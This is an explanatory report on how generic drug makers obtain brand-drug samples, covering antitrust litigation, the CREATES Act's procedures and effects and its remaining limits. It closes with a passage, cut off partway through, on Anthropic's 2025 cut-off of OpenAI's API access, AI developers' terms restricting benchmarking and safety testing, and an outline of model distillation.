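The court could reach this result without deciding that Vyera had a duty to sell to its competitors, because Vyera had used contracts to stop other firms from selling to them. Mylan had also challenged Celgene's distribution contracts and lost that part of its case. But Celgene's contracts had a plausible safety purpose, while Vyera's served to keep tablets away from generic companies. The judgment is therefore a strong precedent against such resale limits, but it helps a company much less if its only complaint is that the manufacturer will not sell to it.

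### How long relief took

The table counts from the first known request for samples in each dispute, with two exceptions. The Revlimid count starts in August 2009, when Mylan began trying to obtain samples, according to its complaint, although it did not write to Celgene until May 2013. The Vyera count starts in the year the company acquired the drug.

| Case | Starting point | Suit filed | Relief | Approximate years from start | Result |
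|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actelion v. Apotex | June 2010 | September 2012 | After October 2013 | More than 3 | Samples for some companies |
| Mylan v. Celgene, Thalomid | October 2004 | April 2014 | 2019 | 15 | $62 million, covering both drugs |
| Mylan v. Celgene, Revlimid | August 2009 | April 2014 | 2019 | 10 | Included in the $62 million |
| Union class action, Thalomid and Revlimid | October 2004 | 2014 | 2019 | 15 | $55 million, as agreed in 2019 |
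| Tracleer class action | June 2010 | November 2018 | July 2026 | 16 | $65 million |
| FTC v. Vyera (Shkreli) | 2015 | January 2020 | January 2022 | 6 | $64.6 million and a lifetime ban |

The courts caused only part of this delay. Mylan's exchange with the FDA over its Thalomid testing plans lasted 20 months, and after giving up on the drug in 2009, Mylan waited almost five years to sue. The class action plaintiffs could claim only for overpayments, so they had little to sue over until a generic version should have been on sale. But even after filing its complaint, Mylan waited about five years and received only money.

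### Why so few rulings settled the law

Judges Hillman, Salas and Russell each let claims proceed without deciding the main question, because the motions before them did not require it. On a motion to dismiss, a US judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. On a motion for summary judgment, which would end the case without a trial, the judge asks whether a jury could reasonably find for the other side.

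Only a trial could have decided that, and both sides had reasons to avoid one. A company that loses a federal antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused, and it risks setting a precedent that other generic companies could use. A generic company wants samples or compensation and gains little from clarifying the law for its competitors. It would also have to prove when it would have entered the market with the samples, which means showing that the FDA would have approved its copy and that the patents would not have blocked it.

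By March 2019, Shen could cite only a handful of antitrust cases over drug samples. Most of those that survived a motion to dismiss had settled, and the two still open were more than four years old. The later settlements ended those disputes without resolving the legal questions. A generic company still did not know whether it needed a prior course of dealing with the brand company, whether the brand company could ignore a request until the FDA had approved the testing plans, or how far a real safety programme excused a refusal. No appeals court had ruled on whether a brand company must sell samples directly to a generic competitor.

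### Whether the suits worked

There is a reasonable case that the suits worked. A general statute from 1890 reached a practice its drafters could not have foreseen, and judges separated weak claims from strong ones. Actelion agreed to supply samples after it failed to get the counterclaims dismissed, and paid $65 million after its internal documents came to light. Shkreli lost his profits and his career in the industry. The courts' caution also had some value, since a broad duty to deal would apply to every monopolist, including many with good reasons to refuse a competitor.

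The sums look small next to the sales at stake. Revlimid brought in about $9.7 billion worldwide in 2018, so Mylan's $62 million amounted to less than three days' revenue. Patents protected much of that revenue, and nobody can say how much of it came from withholding samples. Tracleer allows a closer comparison, because the class claimed only for the period after the drug's patent had expired. If Actelion repaid half of its overcharges, up to a decade later, withholding samples was still profitable before legal costs. A company that expected the same outcome would have had little financial reason to sell samples.

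Antitrust law was an even weaker way to obtain the drug. A generic company needs samples at the start of a development process that takes years, and later compensation does not replace the lost time. Even the FTC's victory came too late to help with testing, since the FDA had approved the first generic version of Daraprim in February 2020, nearly two years before Cote's judgment.

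## How the CREATES Act compels a sale

The CREATES Act gave generic companies a right to samples that does not depend on antitrust law. The president signed it on December 20, 2019, as part of a large spending bill, and it took effect the same day. Under the Act, now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a generic company that has followed the required steps can sue in federal court if the brand company has not delivered samples within 31 days. If the generic company wins, the court must order the brand company to sell it the samples.

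The right covers nearly every approved drug, including those with no safety programme. It also covers any device marketed for use with the drug, if the generic company needs the device to win approval. Companies developing modified versions of existing drugs can also sue, and so can makers of biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs derived from living cells.

### The request

The generic company starts by writing to a named corporate officer of the brand company, by certified or registered mail with a return receipt. The letter must name a contact person, say how to reach that person electronically and in writing, and give a delivery address. The generic company must later prove that it met these requirements, so it could lose the case over a careless letter. An earlier version of the bill, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved, also allowed requests by email or personal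 delivery.

The receipt sets the date from which the brand company's deadlines run. Mylan had no such date when it first asked for Thalomid, and waited eight months for a reply. *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020), a briefing for brand companies by the law firm Covington, advised them to name an officer on their websites and prepare a standard sales agreement so they could answer in time.

The generic company must ask for "sufficient quantities", which the Act defines as the amount the company itself determines it needs for testing and the FDA's other requirements. A brand company therefore has little room to stall by arguing that 5,000 capsules are too many. The generic company has some reason to keep its request modest, since it pays for every capsule.

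### The FDA's authorization

If the drug is under a restrictive REMS, the generic company also needs a covered product authorization from the FDA. For tests on people, it must submit its study plans, consent forms and information for volunteers, and show that they protect volunteers about as well as the REMS protects patients. For laboratory work alone, it must agree to any conditions the FDA considers necessary.

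The FDA has 120 days to respond to an application. Its *How To Obtain a Covered Product Authorization* (2022), a draft guide for applicants, explains that the agency may ask for more information during that time. If the application has serious gaps, the FDA rejects it and gives reasons, and a new application starts another 120 days. The Act does not limit how many times a company can use an authorization to request samples.

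According to Covington, the FDA already aimed to issue 90 per cent of its old safety determination letters within 60 days, so the new limit gives the agency more time than its own target did. Unlike the target, the limit is a legal deadline, but the Act sets no penalty for missing it.

The authorization must state, as the old letters did, that selling samples under its terms will not violate the REMS. The generic company itself now sends the authorization to the brand company, and the brand company's time to deliver the samples then begins.

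### The deadlines

| Step | Drug without a restrictive REMS | Drug with a restrictive REMS |
|---|---|---|
| FDA responds to the application | Not needed | Within 120 days |
| Brand company makes an offer, if it wants to rely on that offer in court | Within 14 days of receiving the request | Within 20 days of receiving the request |
| Generic company accepts | Within 7 days of receiving the offer | Within 10 days of receiving the offer |
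| Brand company delivers | Within 31 days of receiving the request | Within 31 days of receiving the request or the authorization, whichever comes later |

A generic company that gets its authorization on the first attempt and sends it with the request should therefore have either samples or a right to sue after about 151 days. By comparison, Mylan negotiated for samples of Thalomid for 56 months before giving up.

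The deadlines align less well if the generic company sends its request before it has the FDA's authorization. Coleman describes the brand company's 20 days to make an offer as running from the request or the authorization, but under the statute they run from the request alone. A brand company that waits for the FDA's decision could therefore lose the benefit of making an offer, though it can still avoid liability by delivering on time.

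### The price and terms

The brand company has to sell on "commercially reasonable, market-based terms". Under the Act's definition, the price must be nondiscriminatory and no higher than the drug's most recent wholesale acquisition cost, the manufacturer's list price to wholesalers before discounts. The company must also meet the 31-day delivery deadline and may impose "no additional conditions" on the sale.

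That last rule would have changed the Thalomid dispute the most. A brand company can still ask about insurance or factory inspections, as Celgene did, but an offer that depends on the answers does not meet the definition. Asking also does not pause the 31-day period.

The definition also addresses a concern the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko*, that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms for a forced sale, because Congress set them in advance. But Congress did not limit the list price. If the prices in the Daraprim case were list prices, Vyera's increase from $17.50 to $750 a tablet would have raised the cost of 5,000 tablets from $87,500 to $3.75 million, and the Act would have allowed Vyera to charge a generic company the full amount.

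### What the generic company has to prove

At trial the generic company must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the drug has no restrictive REMS, or the company obtained an authorization and gave the brand company a copy;
- the company had not obtained enough of the drug on the required terms by the day it sued;
- it sent a request in the proper form;
- the brand company did not deliver enough on the required terms by the deadline.

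The generic company could prove most of this with a letter, a postal receipt and a delivery record. It does not have to prove anticompetitive conduct, define a market or show that the brand company has monopoly power in it, so the right applies equally to a drug with many competitors. The judges in the antitrust cases had to consider whether a refusal made economic sense, whether safety was the real motive and whether the two companies had dealt with each other before. None of those questions affects whether the generic company gets its samples under the Act.

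*Statement by Michael A. Carrier* (2019) had urged Congress to pass the bill for this reason. Carrier, a Rutgers law professor who specialises in drug competition, thought that refusing to sell should violate antitrust law when it makes no economic sense. But he warned that courts might still accept a brand company's arguments about safety, liability or its freedom not to deal with rivals.

### The brand company's defences

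The brand company can defeat the claim by proving any one of the following:

- when the request arrived, neither it nor its distributors were making or marketing the drug, and none of them had stock to supply;
- it sells through distributors, has placed no open or implied limits on their sales to generic companies, and the generic company can buy enough from them on the required terms;
- it made a timely offer on the required terms, and the generic company did not accept in time.

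These defences protect a company that has nothing to sell or has left competitors a real way to buy. Vyera could not have used the second defence, because its contracts restricted resale. None of the defences is based on patents, safety or the brand company's reputation.

### The court's orders and the maximum payment

If a generic company wins, the judge orders the defendant to supply samples "without delay" and to pay the company's reasonable legal fees and costs. The judge can issue the order for samples before settling any dispute over money.

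If the brand company delayed "without a legitimate business justification" or disobeyed the order to supply, the court must also award the generic company a sum large enough to deter brand companies from withholding samples. A brand company with a good reason for the delay can avoid this payment, but it must still sell the samples. Unlike in an antitrust case, the generic company does not have to prove what the delay cost it.

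The payment cannot exceed the brand company's revenue from the drug between the end of the 31 days and the day the generic company receives enough samples. Suppose a drug earns $365 million a year, spread evenly, or $1 million a day. The brand company receives the request and the authorization together, and delivers 211 days later. The first 31 days do not count, so the maximum is:

$1 million × (211 − 31) = $180 million

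That maximum grows each day by more than the $645,000 that Celgene could have earned from an order of 1,500 Revlimid capsules. If it were calculated from Revlimid's worldwide sales in 2018, it would pass $62 million, the amount Celgene paid Mylan, on the third day. The Act does not specify whether foreign sales count.

Whether $180 million would deter the company depends on how much it gains by refusing. If generic competition would have taken 80 per cent of the drug's revenue, and the refusal delayed that competition by 180 days, the company keeps about $144 million in sales. An award near the maximum would make the refusal unprofitable. But the maximum depends on revenue during the refusal, while the gain comes years later, when the generic would have gone on sale. If the drug's sales had doubled by then, the gain would be $288 million, more than the maximum award. The judge may also award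 much less than the maximum, since the Act gives no formula for setting smaller awards.

### Liability, shortages and shared safety programmes

Celgene had worried that it would be held responsible for accidents in a generic company's studies. The Act removes most of that risk. A brand company is not liable under federal, state or local law for harm that results from the generic company's failure to follow adequate safeguards when transporting, handling, using or disposing of the drug. Unlike Mylan's promised indemnity, this protection does not depend on the generic company's ability to pay. It does not protect the brand company's reputation if an accident becomes public, and its wording does not cover defects in the drug itself.

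The right generally excludes drugs on the FDA's shortage list, where an order for thousands of units could take medicine from patients. But a generic company can demand samples if the drug has been on the list continuously for more than six months, or if the FDA finds that access is likely to help relieve or prevent a shortage. These exceptions make sense because a lasting shortage is a reason to want another manufacturer.

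Congress also changed a rule that could delay a generic company after it had its samples. If a brand drug had a restrictive REMS, the generic version had to share a single safety programme with it unless the FDA waived the requirement. The two companies had to negotiate the terms, and the brand company again had reason to delay. Carrier told Congress that some of these negotiations had gone on for years, including those over Suboxone, an opioid addiction treatment, and Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug.

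A generic company can now choose a separate programme that uses different methods but achieves the same level of safety. The FDA may still require a shared one if it finds that no separate programme would be adequate. This part of the Act works without a lawsuit, since the generic company no longer needs the brand company's agreement.

Antitrust law still applies alongside the Act, and Covington warned brand companies that withholding samples could lead to an antitrust suit. Insurers and patients have to rely on antitrust law because only a company developing a product can sue under the Act.

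### Objections in Congress

House Republicans mostly accepted the bill's aim but objected to its incentives. At a hearing in March 2019, they worried that generic companies would bring frivolous lawsuits, according to Pink Sheet's *CREATES Act* (2019). Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, supported the bill but also asked the witnesses whether a generic company might sue for money, or to press for a patent settlement, without seriously wanting samples.

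McDermottPlus' *Lowering the Cost of Prescription Drugs* (2019), a consultancy's summary of the hearing, records the replies. Carrier thought it would be easy to tell a company that wanted samples from one that wanted a lawsuit. Chip Davis, who led the generic drug companies' trade association, described a lawsuit as a last resort after good-faith negotiation failed.

Under the CREATES Act, a brand company can defeat an opportunistic suit by offering the drug at list price within two or three weeks. The Act still favors generic companies somewhat, because it entitles only a winning generic company to recover its legal fees.

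The size of the payment caused a sharper dispute when the health subcommittee considered amendments later that month. Greg Gianforte, a Montana Republican, called the penalties "grossly excessive" (Brennan, 2019, *House E&C Subcommittee Advances 5 Bills Related to Generic Competition*). He worried about small companies with a single product, which could owe all their revenue for the period. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, replied that a one-drug company "ripping off consumers" would get no sympathy from him. Pallone pointed out that the maximum covered only the time the company withheld samples.

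Gianforte proposed replacing the revenue limit with the company's profit or triple damages, whichever was higher, but the subcommittee voted this down. He had a point about small companies, because revenue has to cover wages and manufacturing as well as profit. But a company can shorten the period over which revenue is counted by selling sooner.

It also rejected a proposal by Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, to protect any brand company that had made a reasonable, market-based offer. McDermottPlus' *Markup of H.R. 1781, H.R. 938, H.R. 1520* (2019) records Pallone's objection that this would weaken the deterrent. But a week later the full committee voted 51 to 0 for a version that included a defence for companies that made a timely offer. That version kept the revenue limit, which Republicans had also asked to change.

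The brand companies' most serious argument was patient safety, and Carrier told the subcommittee that the FDA's authorization addressed it. For drugs with a restrictive REMS, the agency reviews the testing plans before the brand company has to sell. The Act requires no such review for other drugs, although the FDA has not found that those drugs need such restrictions in ordinary use.

The same hearing covered a rival bill, the FAST Generics Act, which would have let the health secretary make access to samples a condition of a drug's approval. That would have put a regulator in charge of enforcement. Under the CREATES Act, the FDA decides only whether the testing is safe, and the generic company has to sue if the brand company still refuses to sell.

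## What the CREATES Act achieved

Generic companies have seldom had to sue. In the Act's first five years, companies filed only two suits that cited it, according to John Cox's *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* (2024), and both ended before a judge decided what the Act requires. Cox is a lawyer who wants the courts to strike the Act down, yet he reports that the generic industry believes brand-name companies have almost or entirely stopped withholding samples, though there are few public statistics to check this against.

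### Authorizations and lawsuits

The FDA's authorizations roughly indicate demand for samples of drugs under a restrictive REMS. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the agency had issued 60 authorizations since December 2019 and denied two. Under the old system, it had sent 21 safety determination letters by May 2018. The increase is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a generic company had to request each letter separately.

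An authorization is permission to buy, so the count doesn't show how many applicants received samples or how long they waited. It also leaves out drugs without a restrictive REMS, which drew many of the earlier complaints.

Teva, a generic company, brought the first lawsuit in July 2021 over Galafold, a drug made by Amicus Therapeutics. In the second, the brand company sued first, as Actelion had done in 2012. Eisai asked a federal court in Delaware in January 2024 to declare that NewLife Medicals could not sue it for withholding samples of Leqembi, its biological drug for Alzheimer's disease. According to a legal commentary co-written by Ian Swan, Eisai did not believe NewLife intended to develop a copy. Eisai suspected that NewLife would pass the samples to others, some of them in countries where the drug was not approved. No court had yet considered whether a brand company could refuse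 a request for that reason, and this court did not do so either, because Eisai withdrew its suit after the companies discussed the request and before NewLife had filed an answer.

### Teva v. Amicus

Galafold treats Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder. FDAnews' *Teva Sues Amicus for Refusing to Share Galafold Supplies* puts Galafold's price at $315,000 a year per patient and its 2020 revenue at more than $261 million. According to Harris (2021), in *Pharma brand sued under the CREATES Act*, Amicus had no other approved product on the US market, so a generic version threatened most of its business.

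DLA Piper's *Teva v. Amicus* (2021) describes the dispute as Teva presented it in its complaint. Teva asked for two packs in August 2020, and Amicus took almost nine months to deliver them, although the Act allowed 31 days. In March 2021, while still waiting, Teva asked for another 25 packs for laboratory and bioequivalence tests, and said the FDA's view of how much drug such tests usually need supported this number. Amicus offered two. Teva sued on July 13, asking for the samples, its legal fees and a payment large enough to deter Amicus from refusing again.

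Teva dropped its claims about seven weeks later (Moreno, 2021, *Teva Drops Claim That Rival Slowed Generic Development*). Amicus had agreed to supply the quantities Teva wanted, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva's Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*.

The sums at stake help to explain why Amicus gave in. A pack holds 14 capsules, enough for four weeks, so 25 packs would have cost Teva about $600,000. Under the Act's revenue-based maximum, each day of delay added about $715,000, going by Galafold's 2020 revenue, and the deadline for the second request passed around the end of April. By September 3, the day of Moreno's report, the maximum for that request alone had reached roughly:

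$715,000 × 127 days ≈ $91 million

A judge could have awarded far less than the maximum, and the maximum would be lower if only US sales counted. But Amicus was taking this risk over 350 capsules, and it was the kind of one-product company Gianforte had worried about in Congress.

The Act clearly worked better for Teva than antitrust law had for Mylan, but Teva's case was an easy one. Amicus had missed its first deadline by more than seven months and could hardly afford to lose. A larger company with a better excuse for the delay might have kept contesting the case.

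The quick settlement also left the law unclear. DLA Piper had expected the court to decide whether a generic company may request any quantity it likes, how many times it may ask, and whether the two sides must negotiate when they disagree. It also expected disputes over whether the right to related products covers ordinary items such as vials and syringes. Harris was waiting to see whether Amicus would challenge the Act's constitutionality. DLA Piper predicted a wave of further lawsuits, which might have settled some of these questions, but this did not happen.

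### Why the effect is hard to measure

Generic companies request samples by private letter, and nobody has to report a request, a refusal or a sale. Cox notes that data are missing on how many requests companies make for each product, how much they ask for, how much they get and how long it takes. The FDA's 2018 list came closest to being a public record. The FDA took it down partly because the Act now directs requests to the brand companies and disputes to the courts, so no later count exists to compare with the list's 164 inquiries.

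Two suits in five years is weak evidence that brand companies have stopped refusing to provide samples. Suits could be rare because the threat of legal action works, or because generic companies give up without suing. Harris thinks that the cost and risk of going to court may discourage some companies from starting to develop a generic at all. He was writing for Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits and would profit from more of them, but the concern is reasonable. Suits over samples were also rare before the Act, when Shen could cite only a handful.

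The views of people with opposing interests are stronger evidence. Generic companies complained about withheld samples for years and would have good reason to continue if the problem had persisted. Cox, on the other side, accepts that the Act has achieved its main goal of preventing bad conduct. Kades (2021), in *A Canary in the Coal Mine*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Act had "effectively eliminated" two tactics for delaying generic competition. Kades worked at a think tank and favoured stronger antitrust laws. His verdict was somewhat premature, since he testified on the day Teva sued.

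Cox suggests that the lack of disputes may also reflect penalties so heavy that brand companies hand over samples even to requesters who have no right to them. If so, the Act leads brand companies to share more than it requires, but genuine generic companies still get the samples they need.

A more direct test would compare how soon generic versions of hard-to-sample drugs arrived before and after 2019, using similar drugs without access problems as a control. Even a careful study would face serious difficulties, because there are few hard-to-sample drugs and years pass between the first sample and the first sale. Congress also made separate safety programmes easier in the same Act, so the effects of the two reforms are hard to tell apart.

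Counting approvals after 2019 would wrongly credit the Act with generic versions of two drugs from the older disputes, Daraprim and Revlimid. The FDA approved the first generic Daraprim in February 2020, two months after the Act took effect, which is far too soon for a company to have requested samples, tested them and won approval. Natco's right to sell generic Revlimid from March 2022 came from a patent settlement. Generic Tracleer, another drug in those disputes, reached the market in 2019, mostly or entirely before the Act could have mattered.

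### The forecast savings

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the savings several times as the bill moved through Congress. CBO (2018) expected an early version to cut direct federal spending by $3.3 billion from 2019 to 2028. CBO's *H.R. 965* (2019) gave the same figure for 2019 to 2029 and added $0.6 billion in revenue, for a total of $3.9 billion. The Center for Biosimilars reported that CBO forecast savings of more than $3.7 billion over ten years from similar provisions in a Senate bill, partly because generics would arrive one to two years earlier on average. These estimates are close, but they come from one agency analysing much the same text, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

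Shortly before the bill passed, Pink Sheet's *CREATES Act Approaches Finish Line But Legislation May Fail To Launch* was less optimistic, joking that never had so much "been said about something that does so little".

The forecast is almost impossible to check against actual spending. The savings are the difference between what the government spends and what it would have spent without the Act, and only the first is recorded. The forecast saving is also small, peaking at around $600 million a year. That is about one six-hundredth of US spending on prescription drugs in 2019, which Kades puts at almost $370 billion, so spending on a single expensive new medicine could hide it.

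Figures for the whole generic industry don't help much either. Lachman Consultants' *AAM Meeting Tidbits from Day 1* (2025) reports that the FDA received 600 new generic applications in fiscal year 2025, down from 740 the year before, while approvals barely changed, from 694 to 689. The Act has clearly not set off a boom in generic drugs, but the drop in applications is weak evidence of the Act's effect, because these totals cover every kind of generic and most brand drugs were never hard to buy for testing.

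### Patents and other remaining obstacles

A right to samples does nothing about the patents on the original drug, as Teva found with Galafold.

| Date | Event | Months since first request |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Teva asks for two packs | 0 |
| April 2021 | Amicus delivers them | 9 |
| September 2021 | Teva drops its suit after Amicus agrees to supply the rest | 13 |
| October 2022 | Teva notifies Amicus of its application to sell a generic | 26 |
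| November 2022 | Amicus sues Teva for patent infringement | 27 |
| January 2037 | Teva may start selling, under the patent settlement | 198 |

The October 2022 date comes from a case summary by Ex Parte, a legal analytics company. Amicus Therapeutics (2022) sued Teva over several patents a month later, and later sued over another. The settlement lets Teva sell its version from January 30, 2037, with limited exceptions, if the FDA approves it, according to RTTNews' *Amicus Therapeutics Settles Galafold Patent Litigation With Teva*. Amicus was also in patent litigation with two other generic companies, Aurobindo and Lupin. Neither had brought a CREATES suit, so both apparently got enough Galafold to test without going to court. The Act may well have helped all three companies to apply, but so far it has not given patients a cheaper Galafold.

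Generic companies complain in particular about repeated patent suits. When a brand company sues promptly over a patent on the FDA's list, the agency usually has to delay final approval for up to 30 months, which should give a court time to settle the dispute. The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic manufacturers, argues in its *Serial Patent Litigation White Paper* (2025) that some brand companies defeat this purpose by suing again later. It cites an estimate that a patent suit costs about $3.5 million to defend, which a company may be unwilling to spend several times on one product. A December 2025 academic analysis led by Sean Tu supports the complaint. It found that brand companies often obtain several similar patents on a drug and use them in successive suits, according to BioSpace's *Proliferating Patents, Lawsuits Stave Off Pharmas' Generic Competitors*.

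A brand company can patent its safety programme. Jazz Pharmaceuticals held a patent on the computer system that controlled distribution of its narcolepsy drug Xyrem, and had put it on the FDA's patent list. Avadel, which was developing a once-nightly version of the drug, persuaded a Delaware court to order Jazz to remove the patent from the list. Jazz appealed and asked for the order to be suspended in the meantime, which Avadel (2022) opposed. The appeals court upheld the order in February 2023. The CREATES Act helps somewhat by allowing a generic company to use a separate safety programme, but the company still has to design one that the patent does not cover.

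Kades described two more ways to delay competition that a right to samples does not prevent. In a pay-for-delay settlement, the brand company ends a patent dispute by paying the generic company to stay off the market longer. In a product hop, the brand company moves patients to a slightly altered drug shortly before a generic arrives. Allergan, for example, put its Asacol tablet inside a capsule and won approval for it as a new product, Delzicol. Pharmacists cannot automatically replace the new version with a generic copy of the old one. A generic company could use the CREATES Act to get samples of the altered drug, but it would have to start its testing again.

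Product hops may cost far more than withheld samples did. Kades cites an estimate that hops involving just five products raised drug spending by $4.7 billion a year, nearly eight times the peak annual saving the CBO expected from the Act. The comparison is rough because the CBO counted only the effect on the federal budget.

### The complaint that the Act favours generic companies

Cox objects that a company can call itself a generic developer without proving it, decide how much of the drug it needs, turn down the brand company's offer and then sue for the drug's revenue. He believes the Act is unconstitutional because even a brand company that acts in good faith could face ruinous penalties. Neither of the two lawsuits got far enough for a court to consider the question.

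Some of this is overstated. Hogan Lovells' *Key considerations for responding to a CREATES Act request*, written for brand companies, says they can reject a letter that lacks the required details. It also advises them to check whether the sender is developing a drug or acting for someone who is, because the Act does not appear to let middlemen stockpile samples. The defence for a timely offer and the exception for justified delays also protect brand companies that act in good faith, though Cox is right that a company relying on the exception could still have to pay the other side's legal fees.

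His argument about quantity is stronger. Because the Act lets the requester decide how much is sufficient, Amicus could not, on a literal reading, defend itself by offering two more packs once Teva had asked for 25. Having to pay the list price discourages a genuine developer from ordering too much, but not a buyer who can resell the drug at a profit, which is close to what Eisai feared. Congress could address this by requiring some proof of a development programme, but a brand company could then dispute the proof, and similar disputes delayed Mylan for years.

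Other laws also limit the right in ways the Act does not address. Hogan Lovells notes that only companies registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration may receive controlled substances, and that some radioactive medicines may go only to licensed facilities. A brand company that refuses an unregistered buyer is obeying the law, but no court has decided whether such a refusal breaks the rule against additional conditions.

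### How far the Act succeeded

The Act has probably made it rare for a brand company to withhold samples from a serious generic developer. This is its best-supported achievement because both brand and generic companies accept it, though no one has counted the remaining refusals.

There is less evidence about speed. Teva reached an agreement seven weeks after suing, much faster than any antitrust plaintiff, but that was still 13 months after its first letter. Companies that never had to sue may have received their samples within the Act's 31 days, but that is only a plausible guess without records of their requests.

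The evidence that patients have received cheaper drugs because of the Act is weak. The reasoning behind the forecasts is sound. According to Kades, a much cheaper generic typically takes about 90 per cent of a drug's sales within a year, so launching even a few products a year earlier would save a good deal of money. But neither Galafold nor any of the drugs in the earlier court cases is a clear example of the Act bringing a product to market sooner. Where strong patents remain, quicker access to samples may not change when a generic goes on sale.

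## Anthropic's cut-off of OpenAI and the limits on rivals' use

A generic drug company often had to ask the brand-name company for samples before it could test anything. A frontier developer can usually test a rival's released model by opening an account and paying for usage, so disputes in AI have mostly been about what a rival may do with access it already has. The best-known dispute began in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude models.

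### What happened in August 2025

The decision became public on August 1, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was systematically comparing Claude with OpenAI's own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The comparisons covered coding and creative writing, as well as requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, where a developer mainly wants to know whether a model responds safely.

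Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, complained that OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms of service by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of GPT-5's launch. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the relevant clause, which forbids customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service" or to train competing models without Anthropic's express approval.

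OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* adds that she called the decision disappointing because OpenAI's API was still open to Anthropic.

Both companies could have been right. A developer that compares Claude with a model it is about to launch can find and fix its own model's weaknesses before release. If a weakness is in how the model handles self-harm, fixing it makes the product both safer and more competitive. The clause does not define the boundary between testing and building, and Anthropic could act on its own interpretation without consulting anyone else.

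Commercial rivalry played a part. In June 2025 Anthropic had withdrawn most Claude access from Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited limited computing power but also said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic acted specifically to stop OpenAI's safety tests.

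### Whether safety testing continued

Anthropic said it would continue to allow API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse took this as a commitment to OpenAI, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not said whether OpenAI would still qualify.

OpenAI continued to benchmark Claude in some form after the cut-off. In September 2025 it published GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, with results for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released four days after news of the cut-off. OpenAI could have used an ordinary Claude account, so the results do not prove that it had regained API access. GDPval also does not measure safety. The two companies published safety tests of each other's models in late August, but they had run those tests before the cut-off. Anthropic therefore seems to have tolerated benchmarking, but the public evidence does not show whether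 OpenAI could still run safety evaluations.

### What the contracts allow

Other developers restrict competitors too, though their wording differs. The table draws on these documents:

- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026;
- a May 2025 services agreement from OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November;
- Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in a 2025 version, and Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, in a version from June 2026;
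- xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated May 12, and the agreement that replaced it after xAI became part of SpaceX, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27.

| Developer | Competing use | Benchmarking | Publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No access "to build a competing product or service" | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| OpenAI | No use of output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | No specific rule | No specific rule in either document |
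| Google | No use "to develop models that compete with the Services" | Preview products are for "evaluation and testing purposes" | For preview products, customers may not "disclose Generated Output to a third party" without permission; some models are exempt |
| xAI, May 2026 | No use to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with any Service" | No tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services" | Little to publish, given the ban on benchmarking |
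| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | No use of output to train any AI system, unless an order form allows it | No specific rule | "Performance information relating to the Services" is confidential |

OpenAI's clause covers what a customer does with the model's answers, so a rival that only scores those answers has a good argument that it complies. Because Anthropic's clause covers the purpose of the access, a rival would have to explain why it wanted the scores, and a company about to launch a competing model would find that difficult.

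xAI's terms of May 2026 were the strictest. Read literally, they prohibited most safety testing by any business customer, including an independent evaluator with no product to sell. The October agreement leaves out the ban on benchmarking, but a customer that measures Grok, the company's model, may still not be free to publish the scores. The customer does own Grok's answers under the same agreement, so it could argue that an analysis of those answers belongs to it as well.

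Rules against breaking safeguards may obstruct safety testing more than the rules on competition do. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", but testers have to try this to learn whether the safeguards hold. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five developers in November 2025. It found that all five prohibited abuse of the platform, often naming attempts to breach its guardrails, and concluded that the terms would prohibit independent research of this kind despite its importance. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. The addendum would work much like a safe harbour, but only for developers that chose to adopt it.

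### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. They argue that copyright law probably does not protect most model outputs, so a developer may have nothing to license. A claim for breach of contract could then fail because federal copyright law overrides state contract law where a contract would create a similar right. They expect bans on competing use to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful use. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order.

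In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court found the wording deceptive because it suggested that the law itself imposed the restriction. A court might well uphold a clearer clause between two large companies.

A rival that wants to test a model could lose access to it even if it won the argument about the clause. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer that it "reasonably believes" has broken the rule on competing use, and end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Only a duty to supply would stop a developer from cutting off a rival in this way.

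### How distillation works

The strongest argument for keeping rivals out is that testing a model and copying it begin in the same way. A company that wants to copy another's model by distillation goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes or collects many prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers, with the written reasoning if it can get it.
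3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the answers that remain.
5. It tests the student, finds where it still falls short, and writes more prompts for those areas.

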